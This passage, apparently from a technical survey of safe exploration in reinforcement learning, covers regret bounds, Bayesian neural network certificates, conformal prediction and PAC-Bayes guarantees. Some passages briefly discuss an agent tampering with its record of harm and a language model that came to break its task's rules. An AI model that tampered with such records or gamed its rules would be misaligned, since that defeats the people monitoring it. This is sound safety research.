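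The bands can also be very wide because the neural tangent kernel allows rough functions, so its information gain Γ can grow quickly. *Neural Contextual Bandits without Regret* (Kassraie and Krause, 2022) derives a bound on Γ that grows like n^((m−1)/m) for n observations with inputs on the unit sphere in m dimensions. If we ignore constants and logarithms, this bound is about 32,000 for m = 4 and a million observations. The band would then extend roughly 250 standard deviations in each direction. NeuralUCB's regret bound grows like Γ√n, which is about 32 million here, but an agent with rewards between 0 and 1 cannot have a total regret above a million. The paper also proves a useful regret bound for a modified algorithm. Neither this result nor the two earlier ones covers an agent whose errors accumulate over many steps.

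### Why low regret does not imply safety

Regret theorems can resemble safety theorems, because they too hold with probability 1 − δ after a finite number of steps. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, prove bounds of this kind for an agent with a finite number of states and actions. The agent plans with the average model under its posterior and gives each action the score

(1 − P) r + P E

where r is the posterior mean reward, E is the epistemic uncertainty, and P is E divided by its maximum. If the maximum is 1, a familiar action with r = 0.3 and E = 0.1 scores 0.28, while an unfamiliar one with r = 0 and E = 0.8 scores 0.64. The agent is therefore drawn to whatever it knows least about.

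With S states, A actions and discount factor γ, the regret over T steps is at most of the order of

√(SAT)/(1 − γ)^(3/2) + S²A/(1 − γ)²

apart from logarithmic factors. For large T, this matches the best rate any algorithm can achieve. Ma and Lee also bound the number of steps at which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the optimal one. With 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, and ε = 1, that bound is about 4.4 million steps if one ignores constants and logarithms.

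Both bounds extend to Bayesian versions for a broad class of priors, so a Bayesian agent can have a finite-sample guarantee on reward. But the theorems include no cost budget, and a policy that is much worse than optimal could also be dangerous.

Low regret in every environment can conflict with safety. Suppose two environments are identical except for one action that the agent has never tried, which leads to the largest reward in the first and to a crash in the second. Any agent with low regret in the first must eventually try the action. Until then its data are the same in both environments, so it would also try the action in the second and crash. SOOPER and SBSRL avoid this conflict by relying on B and a policy that is safe from the start. They take the action only after data from similar inputs rule out the crash, and if that never happens, they miss the reward.

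## What can be guaranteed if the posterior is taken as correct?

The safe-exploration proofs use a posterior only to build error bands, and the rest of the guarantee comes from the norm bound B. Other researchers take the posterior as given. Some compute how a Bayesian neural network will behave under a policy and prove a bound on that behaviour. Their certificates work on real but small networks, and they apply to the model, not the real environment. Others prove that if the prior gives the true environment some probability, the posterior will continue to do so. Those theorems apply to the real environment, but they need exact inference and a prior that neural networks do not provide.

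### Working backwards from the goal

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, bound the probability that a policy brings a system to a goal region within N steps without first entering an unsafe state. A Bayesian neural network predicts each next state x′ from the current state and action, with added Gaussian noise. Let V_k(x) be the probability of success from state x at step k. At the last step, V_N(x) is 1 inside the goal and 0 everywhere else. At earlier steps it is still 1 inside the goal and 0 in unsafe states, and in all other states

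V_k(x) = E[ V_{k+1}(x′) ]

where the expectation runs over the posterior and the noise. This has no closed form for a neural network, so Wicker and colleagues divide the state space into small cells and compute a lower bound for each cell that holds at every state in it. The simplest version of the algorithm starts at step N, with a bound of 1 for cells inside the goal and 0 for the rest. For each cell at the step before, it then:

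1. picks a threshold v, the highest bound that any nearby cell has one step later;
2. draws a set of weights from the posterior and widens it into a box, in which every weight can vary by a small margin;
3. computes an interval for each output of the network that covers every state in the cell, every set of weights in the box and all but the largest noise;
4. accepts the box if every cell that these intervals touch has a bound of at least v;
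5. repeats steps 2 to 4 for many draws, then multiplies v by the total posterior probability of the accepted boxes and by the probability that the noise stays within its assumed limits.

The product is the cell's bound, and the algorithm moves back another step. The intervals in step 3 come from simple arithmetic. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input between 1.00 and 1.02, their product lies between 0.90 and 1.122. Repeating this through every layer gives limits that no combination of state and weights within their ranges can exceed.

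The bound can be far below the true probability. Interval arithmetic ignores dependencies between quantities, which loosens the bound more as the network gets deeper. In one test, the average bound fell from 0.811 for a network with one hidden layer to 0.621 for one with three. With more posterior draws, the deeper network's average bound rose to 0.867, so the low figure came from limited computation, not a more dangerous policy. The noise limits also reduce the bound at every step. Wicker and colleagues set them to hold with probability 0.99 for each state variable, so with four variables, a state ten steps from the goal cannot have a bound above 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67.

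They tested their method on a point mass moving in a plane around obstacles arranged in three different layouts. Its state had two position and two velocity variables. The dynamics network had one hidden layer of 50 units, and they inferred its posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Certifying 50 steps took six hours on 90 processor cores. An earlier version, *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021), reports certificates for systems as large as a simulated car with 25 dimensions. A grid over the car's whole state space with only ten cells per dimension would have 10²⁵ cells, too many to certify.

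The same recursion can improve a policy. At each cell and step, the algorithm tries 100 actions and keeps the one with the highest bound.

| Obstacle layout | Average bound, original policy | Average bound, improved policy | Cells with a bound above zero, original | Cells with a bound above zero, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.212 | 0.789 | 63.9% | 80.8% |
| V2 | 0.192 | 0.597 | 48.4% | 62.4% |
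| Zigzag | 0.189 | 0.710 | 19.3% | 91.0% |

A cell counts in the last two columns even if its bound is only 1%, so the averages are more informative. The improved policies also succeeded more often in simulation. On Zigzag, the hardest layout, the share of successful trajectories rose from 81.5% to 100%.

### A better certificate from a worse posterior

Wicker and colleagues state that their bounds are valid for one specific posterior. They repeated the V1 experiment with variational inference, which gave epistemic uncertainty five to ten times smaller than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did. The average bound for the original policy was 0.399 with variational inference and 0.212 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They attribute the difference to variational inference's tendency to underestimate uncertainty. The two original policies were not identical, and the gap almost vanished for the improved policies,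 so the difference may not be due to the inference method alone. But nothing in the method penalises overconfidence, and a posterior that wrongly excludes a hazard usually yields a higher bound than one that includes it.

The certificate also departs from the posterior because the model draws new weights at every time step. Chua and colleagues pointed out that real dynamics do not change like that, and they let each particle keep one network. Suppose the posterior gives equal probability to two steering errors, one pushing the car 1 centimetre left at every step and the other 1 centimetre right. There is a wall 10 centimetres away on each side, and the policy does not correct for drift, so under either hypothesis the car hits a wall at the tenth step. If the model redraws the error at every step, the pushes mostly cancel, and the probability of a collision within 20 steps is only about 5%.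 A valid certificate could therefore put the chance of avoiding both walls as high as 94%, although the car crashes under both hypotheses.

Redrawing can also make a policy look more dangerous than it is, just as treating the ten stretches of road as independent made an ice-free trip look less likely than it was.

### Removing the unsafe weights

Sampling gives a simpler kind of certificate. One draws many networks from the posterior, runs each in simulation and counts how many stay safe. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 independent draws are enough to estimate the safe share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) describes work of this type by Cardelli and colleagues on single predictions and by Michelmore and colleagues on driving policies. Lechner and colleagues object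 that a safety probability of 99.9% is not enough for a fleet of millions of vehicles, and that a simulation can only cover a finite time.

Lechner and colleagues aim to guarantee safety with certainty over unlimited time, assuming the designer knows the dynamics exactly. Their policy is a Bayesian neural network that draws a set of weights at each step and uses it to compute an action. A Gaussian distribution over weights gives some probability to extreme values, and therefore usually to dangerous actions, so such a policy is almost never safe with certainty. Lechner and colleagues therefore reject any draw in which a weight lies more than ε from its mean.

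To prove that the remaining weights are safe, Lechner and colleagues look for a set of states with three properties:

- it contains every possible starting state;
- it contains no unsafe state;
- from any state in the set, every permitted choice of weights leads to another state in the set.

A system that starts inside such a set can never leave it, so it stays safe. A second, ordinary neural network g defines the set as all states x where g(x) ≥ 0. After each round of training, a solver searches for a counterexample, such as a state inside the set from which some permitted weights lead the system out. If it finds one, g is retrained with the counterexample added to its training data. If the solver proves that there is none, the certificate is complete. The proof covers all states and all permitted weights, including those never simulated. The procedure then repeats with a larger ε until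 it fails or runs out of time.

The tests used policies with 16 hidden units on an unstable linear system, a pendulum and a collision-avoidance task, each with two or three state variables. When only the weights after the first layer were random, the method certified an ε of two standard deviations on all three tasks. When all weights were random, it certified 0.5 standard deviations on the linear system and 1.5 on the other two. The search took between 40 seconds and 15 minutes. Without training on counterexamples, the method succeeded in only one of six cases, and only with ε at 0.2 standard deviations.

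These limits can remove nearly all of the distribution. If the weights are independent Gaussians, limits of two standard deviations keep about 45% of draws for the pendulum policy with 17 random weights. For the pendulum policy with 65 random weights, limits of 1.5 standard deviations keep about one draw in 11,000. For the linear system's policy, also with 65 random weights, limits of 0.5 standard deviations keep fewer than one in 10²⁷. A designer can still sample by drawing each weight within its limits, but at 0.5 standard deviations each weight varies less than a third as much as before. The certified policy is safe because the limits remove most of the spread that expressed its uncertainty.

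The certificate requires known, deterministic dynamics, which in these experiments are also piecewise linear. Lechner and colleagues sketch how an agent could use it for safe exploration, by drawing weights from the certified set and keeping each policy update inside that set. If the dynamics came from a learned model, the proof would cover only that model and would not apply on an icy road that the model does not represent.

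### The truth keeps some of its probability

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) make the strongest case for a guarantee from Bayesian reasoning itself in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Their agent considers a finite or countably infinite list of theories, each of which gives probabilities for future observations and for harm from any action. They assume that one theory on the list is true and has a prior probability above zero, and that the agent computes its posterior exactly. The observations can depend on one another and on the agent's choices.

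The main result is that the true theory is unlikely ever to lose much of its prior probability. Let p*(z) be the probability that the true theory gives to the next observation z, and m(z) the average over all theories, weighted by the posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies the posterior probability of the truth by p*(z)/m(z). Let W be one divided by that posterior probability. Each observation multiplies W by m(z)/p*(z), and the expected value of this factor under the true theory is

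Σ p*(z) × m(z)/p*(z) = Σ m(z) ≤ 1

where the sum runs over observations that are possible under the true theory. So W does not grow on average. A classical result, Ville's inequality, then gives a probability of at most δ that W ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value. In terms of the posterior,

P[ posterior of the truth ≥ δ × prior of the truth, at every step ] ≥ 1 − δ

If the prior gives the truth a probability of 1% and δ is 5%, there is a 95% chance that the truth's posterior probability never falls below 0.05%, however long the agent runs.

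The agent ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent keeps the true theory at every step. As long as it does, the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest probability of harm that any kept theory gives.

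Suppose an agent has four theories with posterior probabilities of 90%, 9.9%, 0.08% and 0.02%, under which the probability of harm from an action is 0.1%, 1%, 30% and 90%, respectively. With α = 0.04%, the agent keeps the first three. The posterior average for harm is about 0.2%, but the bound is 30%. If the agent allows a 5% risk, it would take the action using the average but refuse it using the bound.

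Unlike the network certificates, this is a finite-sample guarantee about the real environment. The truth is fixed and the probability is over the data. The guarantee covers every step and action jointly, so an optimiser cannot defeat it by searching more actions. An ordinary 95% credible set can miss a surprising truth because it leaves out 5% of the posterior. This agent discards so little of the posterior that it keeps even a surprising truth, as long as that truth's prior probability was not too small.

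The bound limits only the risk of each action. Bengio and colleagues note that a 10% risk at each of 25 steps means a 93% chance of harm over the episode.

The argument also covers an agent that might tamper with the record of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system records harm. As long as the recording works, the two make the same predictions, so no data can favour one over the other. With a small enough α, the agent probably keeps both, and if tampering counts as harm under the first, the agent can avoid tampering before it has seen an example.

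### A bandit that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a bandit with ten actions. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list of ten yes-or-no values determines which features earn reward. The agent starts by assigning equal probability to all 1,024 possible lists and can compute its posterior exactly. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous.

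Over 10,000 episodes per setting, the results depended heavily on α. With α near 1, the agent rejected few actions and often died. With α near 0, it rejected almost everything and earned little. At intermediate values, the bound performed about as well as the ordinary posterior average, which caused no deaths when the permitted risk was low. The truth has a prior probability of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee needs α below about 0.00005. At such values the agent does almost nothing, which is discouraging for such a small and well-specified problem.

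For a large α, the bound still exceeded the true probability of harm more often than the theorem requires, but this was because it held for the less dangerous actions. When an action's true probability of harm was 50%, the bound was usually too low, and checking only how often it held overall would not reveal this.

### What remains with a neural network

The result depends on the prior probability of the exact truth, but a Bayesian neural network with a Gaussian prior assigns probability zero to every individual network. The permitted α is then also zero, which makes the theorem vacuous.

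Rounding the weights makes the list of networks finite, but it hardly helps. Suppose a network has 10,000 weights, each with ten possible values, and exactly one setting matches the environment. The prior probability of that setting is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. A wrong network that predicts a crash can block an action until its posterior probability falls below δ × 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. If its average log-likelihood is 0.01 lower per observation than that of the correct network, this takes about 2.3 million observations. Merging networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units would reduce this number too little to matter. Some false alarms might never go away, because a wrong network can match the correct one on all the data the agent collects and still predict harm from an action the agent never takes.

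The true theory may also be missing from the list of candidates. Bengio and colleagues give an example with a fair coin and only two theories, one favouring heads and the other favouring tails by the same amount. The posterior swings infinitely often between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other.

Approximate inference can break the guarantee by understating the probability of the true theory. If it never understated that probability by more than a factor of 10, dividing α by 10 would restore the guarantee. But nobody can check this bound for a neural network, and a small KL divergence does not ensure it, as the earlier example of the truncated posterior shows. An agent that samples from the posterior also needs enough draws to include very improbable theories. For a theory with a posterior probability of 0.00005, it needs about 60,000 draws to have a 95% chance of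 including it.

Bengio and colleagues list approximation error among their open problems, and they ask how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a learned estimate of risk. They also want to limit overcaution, and suggest that a mentor could help do this by demonstrating harmless behaviour.

### Golden handcuffs and a mentor

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, build an agent around such a mentor. They do not assume that the environment is Markov or that mistakes can be undone. The agent uses a universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable environment and more weight to those with shorter programs. The true environment must be computable.

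True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. An agent that has long earned high rewards then has little to gain from a new scheme and much to lose. Suppose its routine is worth 0.8, and a new scheme has a 99% chance of a permanent reward of 1 and a 1% chance of a permanent −L. If the bad outcome were a reward of 0 instead, the scheme would be worth 0.99 and the agent would try it. With L = 100, the scheme is worth −0.01 and the agent keeps its routine.

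The mentor, which can be a person or a trusted program, takes control when even the best available plan has an expected value of −1 or less. With L = 100, this means roughly a 2% chance of a permanent −100. The mentor also takes over at random, so that the agent can learn from the mentor's actions. In the main theorem, a random takeover begins with probability t^(−1/3) at each step t when the agent is in control, and lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. The mentor's share of the time shrinks slowly towards zero. For γ = 0.99, random takeovers alone would still occupy about 70% of the time after a million steps and 26% after a billion.

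Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its best mentor on almost all steps. The number of steps on which it falls short by more than a small amount ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε). The bound holds at every finite T, but its constants are so large that, with one mentor, L = 100 and an environment whose prior weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the bound on total squared shortfall is larger than T, and therefore uninformative, until T is about 2 × 10²².

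The safety theorem shows that the agent's own optimising policy will not trigger an event before a mentor has, provided a short program can recognise that event from the agent's history. If no mentor has ever driven the car onto a frozen lake, and a short program can detect a frozen lake, the agent will not be the first to drive there. The designer therefore does not have to list every hazard in advance. The theorem does not cover harm that only a long program could recognise. It also does not cover anything a mentor has already done, so the guarantee depends on mentors who are themselves safe. Nor does it limit expected cost to a budget.

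No computer can evaluate the universal prior. Ebtekar and Cohen regard it as an idealisation of large neural networks' preference for simple explanations, but that resemblance does not make the theorems apply to a network. The handcuffs work only if the agent keeps some belief in a reward it has never received. The members of an ensemble trained on rewards between 0 and 1 may all predict that −100 never occurs, even in states the agent has not visited, and the agent would then have no reason to call the mentor. A designer can add the pessimism by hand, much as Vashishtha did with negative artificial rewards. The agent's caution in a new situation would then depend on those artificial rewards and on how the network generalises from them, and the proof covers neither.

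## Which methods give finite-sample guarantees, and what do they need?

Conformal prediction and PAC-Bayes bounds give finite-sample guarantees without a correct prior or a norm bound on the dynamics. They work with any network, even one with a crude approximate posterior, but they require data that represent the conditions of use. An agent changes those conditions as it updates its policy, so applying these methods to reinforcement learning mostly means correcting for the change or limiting it.

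### Split conformal prediction

An engineer trains a network on one set of transitions and keeps n others for calibration. Each calibration transition gets a score, such as the absolute error, that measures how badly the network predicted it. These scores are R₁ to Rₙ. The engineer cannot yet compute Rₙ₊₁, the score of the next transition.

Suppose that the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, as they are when the transitions are independent draws from one process. Their order then carries no information, so the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1. Leaving ties aside,

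P( rank of Rₙ₊₁ ≤ k ) = k/(n + 1)

The new score has rank k or lower exactly when it is no larger than the kth smallest calibration score. For an error level α, the engineer therefore uses the smallest k for which k/(n + 1) is at least 1 − α:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The prediction set contains every outcome whose score would be at most the kth smallest calibration score.

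With 99 calibration scores and α = 5%, k is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.4 metres, the interval is the network's prediction ± 0.4 metres, and it contains the car's next position with probability 95%. With α = 0.1%, the threshold is finite only if there are at least 999 scores.

This argument holds however good or bad the network is. A poor network makes large errors on the calibration data, so its interval is wide. But the calibration data must be separate from the training data, because a network usually fits the examples it trained on better than new ones.

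### Using the posterior as the score

Absolute error gives an interval of the same width everywhere. A Bayesian neural network can make the width depend on the input. If m(x) and s(x) are the mean and standard deviation of its prediction, the engineer can use the score

|y − m(x)| / s(x)

and the interval becomes m(x) ± q s(x), where q is the calibrated threshold. Suppose s is 0.05 metres on dry road and 0.33 metres on ice, and q is 2.4. The interval is then ± 0.12 metres on dry road and ± 0.79 metres on ice.

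Calibration cancels any error that scales all the standard deviations by the same factor. If every standard deviation were a third as large, every score would triple, q would rise to 7.2 and the intervals would stay the same. Calibration cannot correct a posterior that is overconfident only on ice, because the same q applies to all inputs.

Deliu and Liseo use the posterior predictive density as the score, so the set contains the outcomes whose density is high enough. If a car might pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, this set can consist of two separate intervals, whereas an interval around the mean would be centred on the obstacle. The set's coverage holds for any prior, model and sample size.

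Full conformal prediction avoids splitting the data. It adds a candidate outcome to the dataset, recomputes the posterior, checks whether the candidate's score is unusual, and repeats this for every candidate. With a grid of 200 candidates, one prediction requires computing 200 posteriors. That is feasible for models whose posteriors have simple formulas, but a neural network would normally need the split version.

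### What the 95% averages over

The guarantee is for marginal coverage, which is averaged over inputs. The earlier car had marginal coverage of 95%, even though its bands contained the true value only 57% of the time on ice. Conditional coverage would require 95% on ice as well. An engineer can calibrate ice and dry road separately, given at least 19 scores for each, but cannot do this for every state in a continuous space. Without further assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee conditional coverage at every such state and still give informative intervals.

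Marginal coverage is also an average over calibration sets. With 99 independent scores and the 95th smallest as the threshold, about one calibration set in 40 gives true coverage below 90%. The engineer has only one calibration set and cannot tell whether it is one of these. Using the 98th smallest score instead widens the intervals but ensures that, with probability at least 95% over calibration sets, the threshold's true coverage is at least 95%.

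### When calibration removes useful caution

Scemama and Kapusta (2023), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Coverage*, found that combining the two methods can do worse on unfamiliar inputs than using the posterior alone. The reason to combine them is that calibration should give coverage on familiar inputs and the posterior should give caution on unfamiliar ones. Scemama and Kapusta trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and compared ordinary 95% credible sets of labels with conformal sets calibrated on 1,000 images. The table gives results on the calibration images.

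| Inference method | Coverage of the credible sets | Average labels per credible set | Average labels per conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88% | 1.38 | 2.12 |
| Ensemble of five | 95% | 1.76 | 1.72 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 99% | 2.97 | 1.85 |
| Stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99% | 2.82 | 1.80 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 99% | 4.96 | 2.06 |

The last three methods were underconfident on familiar images, which Scemama and Kapusta connect to Bayesian classifiers' tendency to overestimate label noise. Calibration therefore made their sets smaller. On heavily corrupted images, the smaller sets missed the true label more often, so coverage fell by about 20 percentage points for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and about 10 for variational inference.

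A second test used scans of 11 organ classes, with training and calibration on one viewing angle and testing on another. On the new angle, calibration lowered the coverage of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo by about 21 percentage points. The single network had been overconfident, so calibration enlarged its sets and raised its coverage on the new angle by about 10 points.

The size of these effects may differ for newer networks, but the mechanism should be the same. Calibration shrinks prediction sets that are larger than the calibration data requires, but the larger sets may be needed on other data. A simple precaution is to use the union of the credible set and the conformal set. The union keeps the conformal guarantee on data like the calibration data and never covers less than the credible set.

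### From one prediction to a trajectory

An agent needs its predictions to hold over a whole plan. One solution, described earlier, is to treat each trajectory as a single observation and calibrate its largest error. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) refines this by multiplying the error at each step by a weight before taking the maximum. Suppose errors are typically 1 centimetre at the first step and 10 at the tenth. Without weights, the late errors set the width of the band at every step, perhaps 20 centimetres. Weighting first-step errors ten times as heavily as tenth-step errors can shrink the band at the first step to 2 centimetres.

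Their method then works as follows:

1. Train a neural network to predict the next state, with most attention to the parts of the state that matter for safety.
2. Use conformal prediction to put intervals around its predictions.
3. Compute all the states that the system could reach within those intervals over the next K steps.
4. Check whether any of them is unsafe.

Wicker and colleagues also computed reachable states, but their certificates applied to the model. Ma and colleagues derive their intervals from the model's measured errors, so their conclusion can apply to the real system. Their method allows random dynamics and does not assume that the dynamics are smooth. They also train the policy to earn reward while lengthening the period over which they can verify safety. In seven settings, including lane following and drone control, they report stronger provable guarantees than those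 of existing safe reinforcement learning methods, with high average reward.

Safety here means that the whole trajectory avoids unsafe states with a stated probability. This can be converted into a limit on expected cost. If a safe trajectory has zero cost, an unsafe one has a cost of at most 10, and the failure probability is at most 5%, the expected cost is at most 0.5.

A new policy generally needs new calibration data, and collecting them on a real car means driving with a policy that nobody has certified. A simulator avoids this danger, but the guarantee then depends on the simulator's accuracy.

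Some tasks have no fixed end, so nobody ever observes the full return. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, calibrate on a substitute. They add up the discounted rewards for h observed steps and use a learned model of returns to fill in the rest:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ₋₁ + γʰG′

where G′ is a random draw from the learned distribution of returns at the state reached after h steps. With γ = 0.9, an error of 10 in G′ changes G by about 3.5 if h is 10 and by about 0.05 if h is 50. More observed steps therefore reduce the influence of the model, but they require longer trajectories.

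Transitions from the same trajectory depend on one another, so Gan and colleagues draw their calibration examples at random from a large store. To evaluate a policy other than the one that collected the data, they give more weight in the sampling to examples that the new policy would be more likely to meet. This makes exchangeability approximately true. The method gives no finite-sample guarantee, because its coverage bounds hold only as the amount of data grows, with extra terms for errors in the return model and in the sampling weights. In synthetic environments and Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, its intervals had better coverage than those taken directly from the learned distribution.

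### Adjusting the policy until its risk fits

The methods so far take a policy and measure the uncertainty about what it will do. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster and colleagues instead choose the policy by calibration. They start with a safe reference policy π₀, whose expected loss is at most the user's tolerance α, and an optimised policy π₁ that may be unsafe. For the first update, the method has five steps:

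1. Run π₀ and record each context, action and loss. Use some of the records to train π₁ and keep the others for calibration.
2. For a number β, called the cap, define a constrained policy whose probability for action a in context x is proportional to min( π₁(a | x), β π₀(a | x) ).
3. Estimate its risk as a weighted average of the calibration losses. The weight of each action is its probability under the constrained policy divided by its probability under π₀. Include one imaginary action with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss.
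4. Begin with a cap so low that the constrained policy equals π₀. Raise it until the estimated risk exceeds α, and keep the last value that passed.
5. To act, draw an action from π₁ and accept it with probability min( 1, β π₀/π₁ ). If it is rejected, draw again.

Step 5, called rejection sampling, draws actions from the constrained policy without computing the sum needed to turn its proportions into probabilities. This is useful when there are too many possible actions to list.

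Suppose a car can drive a route slowly or fast. The safe policy drives fast 10% of the time and the optimised policy 80%. In 100 calibration trips under the safe policy, the car drove fast on ten and caused harm on two of those ten. It caused no harm on the slow trips. The loss is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, and the tolerance is 10%.

| Cap β | Probability of driving fast | Weight of each fast trip | Estimated risk |
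|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 10% | 1 | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 2 | 5.9% |
| 1 | 33% | 3.3 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 5 | 14.3% |
| 8 | 80% | 8 | 22.2% |

With these five caps to choose from, the agent uses β = 1. It accepts every slow proposal from the optimised policy and one in eight of the fast ones, so a third of its trips are fast. The imaginary trip accounts for about a third of the estimated risk in every row because there are only 100 trips.

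Computing the weights requires no model of the environment, because they depend only on action probabilities already available to the agent. The upward search also addresses the earlier selection problem, in which an optimiser picks a policy whose risk estimate is too low. Once a cap fails, the search cannot choose a higher one that happens to look safe.

### What the theorem promises

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the constrained policy is at most

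α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where B is the largest possible loss. The number ε measures stability: it is the average relative change in the chosen cap when a different observation is left out of the data. With α = 10%, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 14.5%. The theorem requires that:

- the reference policy's expected loss is at most α;
- every loss lies between 0 and B;
- all the policies give positive probability to the same actions;
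- some cap always passes the test in step 4;
- the agent uses the exact weights.

Capping the ratio also ensures that the policy changes smoothly with β, which the proof requires. This condition is easier to accept than a smoothness assumption about unknown dynamics, because it concerns probabilities the agent sets itself. But ε depends on the unknown distribution of the data, and the theorem does not give its value.

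After the first update, the calibration data come from several policies, each chosen using earlier results. The exact weights then involve a sum over every ordering of the data, and twenty observations have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. Prinster and colleagues therefore treat the past policies as a single mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples. These approximations make the method practical, but the theorem does not cover them.

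The guarantee holds only on average over contexts and calibration sets, so it is weaker than the safety guarantee defined at the start, which allows only a small probability that any deployed policy exceeds its budget. If nine calibration sets in ten led to a policy with a 5% risk and the tenth led to one with a 55% risk, the average risk would be 10%, which would meet a 10% tolerance. Prinster and colleagues consider an average suitable for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, but less informative about a single decision.

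The theorem also assumes that contexts are drawn from a distribution the policy does not affect, but in a Markov decision process the policy affects which states the agent visits. An agent could treat a whole episode as one action, but the probability ratios then multiply across steps. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives about 13,800 for the episode. Capping the episode's ratio at 2 allows a typical ratio of only 1.007 per step, so the policy can move away from the reference only very slowly.

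### How the method performed

The experiments used question answering, data selection and sequence design. The question-answering test evaluated a related theorem about choosing a threshold and did not adjust a policy. It used answers to about 4,850 medical questions. A language model had split each answer into separate claims, and the method removed those with low confidence scores to limit the share of false claims among the rest.

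The share of false claims in an answer can rise as the threshold gets stricter. An answer with one false claim in ten has a 10% share, but if only the false claim survives a stricter threshold, the share rises to 100%. Standard conformal risk control assumes that stricter settings never increase the loss. Prinster and colleagues drop this assumption and search from the strictest threshold downwards. Over 25 random splits of the data, their method kept the false share at or below each of 20 targets from 0.5% to 10%, and retained at least as many true claims as two alternatives. However, their theorem requires a smoothness condition, and the false share jumps whenever the threshold passes a claim, so the result supports the procedure more than the bound.

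In the second experiment, an agent chose which records to label from datasets on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. It used a Gaussian process to favour records with high posterior variance, a measure of epistemic uncertainty. These records were more likely to break an artificial feasibility rule, and the cap limited this risk. With a tolerance of 20%, the method kept the violation rate at the target and still reduced prediction error, sometimes to a lower level than without the cap. The agent started with 48 records, only about ten of them for calibration. With ten equally weighted records, the imaginary action alone contributes 9 percentage points to the estimated risk, so the agent had little room to explore at first.

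The third experiment applied the cap to the small language model described earlier, which had come to break its task's rules in most of its proposals. The cap controlled the violation rate while the sequences continued to improve. The best results came with tolerances above 60%, where the capped model slightly outperformed the uncapped one, probably because it wasted fewer trials. A tolerance of 60% makes sense when a violation wastes one laboratory test, but we can infer little from these results about how much an agent could learn if violations injured people.

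Another test compared the method with a standard approach to constrained Bayesian optimisation on a two-dimensional function. With the standard approach, violations exceeded a 40% tolerance at all three settings tried. Adding the cap brought them well below 40%, with similar or better reward.

### Testing every policy before it is used

Prinster and colleagues contrast their guarantee, which holds on average, with that of Seldonian algorithms, introduced by Thomas and colleagues in 2019. A Seldonian algorithm returns a solution only if a test on the data shows, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the solution meets the user's constraints. Repeating this test can give a guarantee of the form defined at the start.

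Suppose the total cost of an episode lies between 0 and 1, and the agent has a safe policy to begin with. It fixes a candidate policy, runs n fresh episodes with its current policy, and reweights their costs by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the episode's actions. If that ratio is never above β, Hoeffding's inequality gives a safety margin for the jth test:

β √( ln(1/δⱼ) / (2n) )

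The agent adopts the candidate only if its estimated cost plus this margin is within the budget, and otherwise keeps the current policy. Setting δⱼ = δ/(j(j + 1)) makes the failure probabilities add up to δ over an unlimited number of tests. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent uses meets the budget.

Unlike SOOPER and SBSRL, this procedure needs no norm bound on the dynamics, but it needs a lot of data. With δ = 5%, β = 2 and 1,000 episodes per test, the margin is 0.086 at the first test and 0.156 at the hundredth. If the budget is 0.1, the hundredth candidate cannot pass even with an estimated cost of zero. Reducing the margin at that test to 0.05 takes about 9,800 episodes, all under the current policy. The problem of multiplying ratios described earlier also applies, so each candidate must stay close to its predecessor. A Bayesian neural network can help find candidates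 that are likely to pass, and the test still limits the harm if the candidates are bad.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound applies directly to a distribution over networks (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Let R(w) be the probability that the policy network with weights w causes harm in a new episode, and R̂(w) the share of n independent test episodes in which it does. Choose a distribution P over weights before seeing those episodes. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

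E_Q[R(w)] ≤ E_Q[R̂(w)] + √( ( KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / (2n) )

P is usually called the prior and Q the posterior, but Q does not have to come from Bayes' rule. It can be a mean-field Gaussian, and the bound holds however far that Gaussian is from the exact posterior. The guarantee applies to an agent that draws a network from Q for each episode.

The proof shows why P need not be correct:

1. For any fixed network, R̂(w) is probably close to R(w). More precisely, the average of exp( 2n(R(w) − R̂(w))² ) over possible test data is at most 2√n.
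2. P does not depend on the test data, so the same limit applies after averaging over P. By Markov's inequality, the average over P is at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.
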